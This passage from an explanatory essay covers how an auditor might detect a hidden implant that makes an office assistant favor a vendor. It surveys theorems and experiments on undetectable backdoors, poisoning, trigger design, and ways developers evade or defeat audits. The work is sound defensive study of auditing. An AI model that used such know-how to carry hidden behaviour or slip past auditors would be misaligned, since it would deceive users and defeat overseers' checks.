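To prevent this kind of preparation, Godinot and colleagues hide the questions that count in a larger set. In an ordinary audit with 400 questions, split equally between two groups of people, a company can conceal a gap of one percentage point by falsifying just two answers. If the auditor secretly knows the true answers to 20 of the questions, the chance of catching a false answer is about 1 − (1 − 2/400)²⁰, or 10%. A company that doesn't know which questions count has to falsify many more. If it falsifies a tenth of its answers, the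 chance rises to 88%.

The office assistant's developer should have to hand over the weights before the auditor chooses the tests. Keeping the passages of ordinary text secret would add little, since the disguised Musk model defeated Diff Mining on general text unlike its training examples. Keeping secret which matrices and words the auditor will examine would help more, because two of the disguises depended on knowing them.

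The purchasing questions are probably the most important thing to keep secret. A developer who knew them could train the assistant to answer those questions fairly and favor Brindlow on all others. Without them, the developer would have to make the assistant fair on any purchasing question the auditor might ask, which would remove the always-on favoritism. To catch the hospital version in the same way, the auditor would also have to vary who the user claims to be.

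## Do theorems settle whether a hidden change can be found?

A future comparison may expose an implant that every current method misses. Cryptographers have therefore tried to settle the question by proving that some hidden changes escape every practical test, including tests nobody has invented yet. Other theorists have proved that some kinds of implant cannot be hidden this well. These results don't conflict, because they make different assumptions about the network, how the implant gets into it, and what the auditor compares it with.

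### Two meanings of "undetectable"

Honest training involves random choices, so it could produce many different files. The definitions therefore compare all the files that honest training might produce with all those that dishonest training might produce. The auditor receives one file and guesses whether it came from honest or dishonest training.

Statistical undetectability means that the collections of honest and dishonest files are almost identical. The usual measure is total variation distance, the largest difference any test could achieve between how often it flags dishonest files and how often it flags honest ones. If the distance is 0.02 and both kinds of file are equally likely, the best possible test is right 51% of the time, however much computing power the auditor has.

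Computational undetectability is a weaker property, because a test that works may exist, but no efficient algorithm can carry it out. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the model. Proofs of computational undetectability assume that some mathematical problem is hard.

Whether a result applies also depends on the auditor's access. Some results cover only black-box audits, while others cover white-box audits, in which the auditor also has the weights, as the office assistant's auditor does.

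### Secrets in the starting weights

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays another company to train its loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering the application very slightly.

Their black-box result covers every classifier and relies on the security of digital signatures. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find a single input on which the original and altered models disagree, even if it reads the weights. But the researchers did not try to hide the added mechanism from someone who reads the weights, so an auditor with the base model could see that the developer had added something but could not trigger it. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a similar result for language models, in which nobody can efficiently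 trigger the backdoor but its presence is not fully hidden.

The white-box results of Goldwasser and colleagues cover only networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. They assume the company uses the agreed data and training method and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one if certain problems about high-dimensional grids, or the statistical problem sparse PCA, are as hard as they seem.

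Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that a backdoor can be statistically undetectable in some deep networks. The first layer must again be random and fixed, and it must compress its input. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, the total variation distance is about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. Compressing a million numbers into 100 would give 0.01. The backdoor lets its owner take any input and find a different one that the model treats as nearly identical. That could help someone fool a recognition system, but it wouldn't make an assistant favor a company.

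Both white-box results depend on hiding a secret in random numbers drawn before training starts. A trusted base model has already fixed those numbers, so the developer can't hide the secret there without changing the first layer, which honest training would have left alone. If the suspect's first layer matches the base's, the developer did not plant this kind of backdoor there.

Obfuscation could in principle hide backdoors in a much wider range of networks, including language models. Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. But Bogdanov and colleagues point out that these constructions are far from practical and that the honest models in the comparison must also contain obfuscated programs. An ordinary base model contains none, so an added one would be easy to notice.

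### A backdoor under added noise

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) has the result closest to an audit with a known base model. It starts with a trained image classifier and considers two altered copies. One has random noise added to some of its weights, and the other has the same kind of noise plus a backdoor. If sparse PCA is computationally hard, no efficient algorithm can tell the two copies apart with any fixed advantage over random guessing as the layers grow wider. Knowing the original weights doesn't help, because subtracting them leaves pure noise in one case and noise with a faint pattern in the other, and the theorem covers the task of telling those two apart.

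Sparse PCA is the problem of detecting whether a set of random vectors varies slightly more along one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. An auditor could do this by trying every combination of coordinates, but that would take too long because there are more than 10¹⁴¹ ways to choose 64 coordinates out of 4,096. A spread-out change below the singular-value threshold is different because it leaves no sign in the top singular value.

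Nobody has proved that sparse PCA is hard. The main evidence is its link to the problem of finding a group of people who all know each other in a large random network of acquaintances. Most researchers believe that finding the group is infeasible when it is much smaller than the square root of the network's size. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is weaker than those usual in cryptography, because it includes no formula for how fast the auditor's advantage shrinks. So it gives no figure for that advantage at any particular network size.

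In some of their own experiments, a very simple test would have worked:

| Classifier and images | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy with noise only | Accuracy with noise and backdoor | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, everyday objects | 86.8% | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 94.3% | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| Vision transformer, everyday objects | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |

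An auditor who knew the original model's accuracy could often have picked out the backdoored ResNet models just by measuring their accuracy on ordinary images, though the vision transformer would have passed this check. Three published detectors did little better than chance across all the models, but they examined each model without comparing it with its base.

The choice of reference model matters more for the audit, because the theorem compares the backdoored model with a noised copy of the base model, not with the base model itself. An auditor who subtracts the base model's weights will see the noise immediately. The researchers argue that the noise is harmless because the noised copy gives almost exactly the same answers as the original, so a sound detector must accept it. That is right for a detector that only decides whether a model has a backdoor, but an auditor can also ask why the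 noise is there. Fine-tuning doesn't normally add random noise, and when Altaf gave a small language model noise as large as a real update, its math score collapsed. If the developer says the noise does nothing, the auditor can ask them to restore the original weights, since users would lose nothing.

Bundling the hidden change with a legitimate update makes this demand harder to enforce. An auditor of the office assistant would first have to recognize part of the difference from the base weights as noise, and restoring those weights would erase the office training too. Separating the two changes would probably require training records or an earlier checkpoint. The theorem covers only image classifiers, and nobody has extended it to a language model that has also had ordinary fine-tuning.

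### Implants that training puts there

In all these constructions, the developer directly sets some of the weights or the random numbers behind them. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that training on labeled examples cannot produce the same kind of secrecy.

Every backdoor has a rule that determines which inputs trigger it. To install the rule by training, a developer shows the model many inputs, some paired with the bad response and the rest with normal ones. If this works, the model applies the rule to inputs it has never seen, so the training procedure has learned the rule from examples. An auditor with equally many labeled examples can run the same procedure and get a model that applies the rule about as well. If no efficient algorithm can learn a rule from examples, efficient training can't install it.

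Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. Under a simple rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a scrambled rule, every position had a secret weight, and whether a list was a trigger depended on the remainder when the weighted sum was divided by 1,024. The table gives the accuracy of each side after training with 10,000 triggers, where 50% is chance.

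| | Simple rule | Scrambled rule |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model, on new lists | 86–94% | 50–51% |
| Auditor's reconstruction, on new lists | 85–93% | 48–51% |
| Backdoored model, on its own training lists | 90–94% | 82–87% |

The models memorized many of the scrambled examples but learned nothing they could apply to new ones. Backdoors triggered by a sentence structure, a writing style or a statistical pattern of words gave similar results, with the auditor's accuracy within two percentage points of the attacker's.

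The proof assumes that the auditor has labeled examples of triggers, but the auditor of the office assistant has none. Kaneko says that the result concerns reconstructing a rule, not detecting a backdoor or finding a first trigger. In one experiment, the auditor got examples by running an existing search tool on the backdoored model. This worked well when the trigger was one or two strings. When it was a combination of three to eight strings, the auditor needed roughly three times as many examples as with perfect labels, and with ten strings, most runs failed. The tool also had the exact sentence that the backdoor produced. Favoritism toward Brindlow has no fixed wording, so even labeling the examples would require judgment.

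The proof also assumes that the secret reaches the model only through the labels. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a developer who edits weights directly or chooses the random numbers to suit the implant, and nothing prevents the office assistant's developer from doing either. It also doesn't cover some implants that are trained in. In Khilar's most effective disguise, training used the trigger to suppress the evidence, so the labels were not the only route. The theorem constrains an outsider who can only slip examples into the data much more than it constrains the developer.

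The auditor could try to make the assumption true by repeating the training. The developer would hand over the data and the recipe, the auditor would supply the random numbers, and both would start from the known base model. If the results matched, the auditor could rule out direct edits and search the data for any remaining favoritism. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss an option that takes less work for the auditor, in which the developer proves cryptographically that it ran the training correctly. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. They also warn that such checks suit a company that only supplies computing power, and that one that also supplies the expertise is much harder to check.

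### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

An auditor who can't find an implant in advance might still catch it in use. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game about functions that answer yes or no. An attacker picks an original function, and a trigger is then chosen at random. The attacker must produce a backdoored function that disagrees with the original on the trigger but on at most a share ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and must say which.

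The defender's prospects depend on ε and on d, the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the available functions are. It is the largest number of inputs on which they can produce every possible pattern of answers. With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

at least 1 − 15dε and at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2,

except that it never falls below one half, because the defender can always guess. For d = 1,001, the bounds are:

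| Largest share of inputs on which the answer changes (ε) | Guaranteed chance is at least | Guaranteed chance is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50% |

The defender does worse as the backdoor affects more inputs, because the defender doesn't have the original function and has to guess its answer from the suspect's other answers. When the backdoor affects one input in a million, the winning strategy is to take many samples of about 200,000 answers each, make a prediction from each sample, and flag the input if the majority prediction disagrees with the suspect's answer. At most about a fifth of the samples will contain an altered answer. If the backdoor affects more inputs, the samples must be smaller to stay mostly clean, and the predictions get worse.

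Someone who had the original function could always detect the change by running both the original and the changed function and comparing their answers. For the office assistant, the original would be the assistant that honest training would have produced, and the base model only approximates it. A control fine-tune would be a better approximation but would still differ from the original in many harmless ways.

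The favorable rows of the table don't apply to large language models. If d were 7 billion, the lower bound would be better than chance only for backdoors affecting fewer than about one input in 210 billion. The game also requires the attacker's method to work for a random trigger, whereas the Brindlow developer would choose hospitals as the trigger because they buy copiers. If the attacker could choose the trigger, the original and backdoored functions could swap roles, and the defender couldn't tell which was which.

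A defender with limited computing power can lose even when ε is tiny. Christiano and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can use obfuscation to defeat every efficient defense for general programs. They add that the defender in their example would win easily if it knew a secret used to build the program, which is another reason to ask for records of how the developer made the model.

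### The number and distinctness of poisoned examples

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, ask how well anyone could tell whether training data contained poison. They let the detector see the data itself, because an auditor who sees only the trained weights can't do better when the developer uses a standard training method. (If the developer edits the weights afterward, the data may show nothing.)

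Even a detector that knows exactly what clean and poisoned examples look like must make errors at a rate of at least

½ − ½ × (expected number of poisoned examples) × (total variation distance between poisoned and clean examples).

With 500 poisoned examples and a distance of 0.001, the error rate is at least 0.5 − 0.5 × 500 × 0.001, or 25%. At a distance of 0.01, the formula gives a negative number, which places no limit on the error rate. Examples that praise Brindlow differ from ordinary office work by far more than 0.01, so this bound gives the developer no protection.

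The bound depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share, so adding clean data doesn't change it. But dilution weakens the paper's guarantee that detection is possible, which depends on the square of the number of poisoned examples, divided by the total number of examples. Suppose 2% of ordinary examples recommend Brindlow. Among 50,000 examples, that makes about 1,000 recommendations, with a standard deviation of about 31, so 500 extra ones would be 16 standard deviations too many. Among 5 million, it makes about 100,000, with a standard deviation of about 313, so the same 500 would be only 1.6 standard deviations too many. The auditor would then need some other way to tell the planted recommendations from the ordinary ones.

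Pichler and colleagues also prove that no detector can work against every possible kind of poison in realistic data. For images made of 784 black or white pixels, a universal detector with a 10% error rate would need at least 10¹¹⁶ training images, even if clean and poisoned images almost never looked alike. They conclude that a detector must make assumptions about the attacker. The Brindlow auditor can start by basing those assumptions on the list of plausible beneficiaries.

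### Favoritism that acts often

The cryptographic results depend on triggers that almost never occur by accident. Goldwasser and colleagues note that this follows from their definition, because if ordinary inputs often set off the backdoor, anyone could notice it by collecting ordinary inputs and checking the answers.

Suppose honestly trained office assistants recommend Brindlow first in 20% of answers about copiers, and the suspect does so in 40%. In 200 answers, an honest assistant would recommend Brindlow first about 40 times, with a standard deviation of 5.7, and the suspect about 80 times, which is 7 standard deviations more. Asking 200 questions is an efficient test, so favoritism this strong can't be undetectable in either sense, however the developer arranges the weights.

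The hospital version isn't much harder to detect. An auditor could ask the same 200 questions on behalf of 1,000 kinds of workplace. That makes 200,000 questions, which an automated audit could easily handle. Cryptographic secrecy requires a trigger that nobody can guess, such as a 128-bit key, which has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. The assistant would then favor Brindlow only when the text it was reading contained the key, and a hospital's purchasing manager has no reason to type it.

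Triggers that combine several ordinary conditions fall between these extremes. Three conditions with 1,000 possibilities each give a billion combinations, too many to test with 200 questions each. No theorem guarantees that such an implant stays hidden, since a method that reads the weights might find the conditions one at a time. Each added condition also reduces the number of customers the assistant can steer toward Brindlow.

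The 200-question test also depends on the auditor knowing the 20% figure for honest assistants. If honest training would produce the same 40%, the suspect may be indistinguishable from an honest model.
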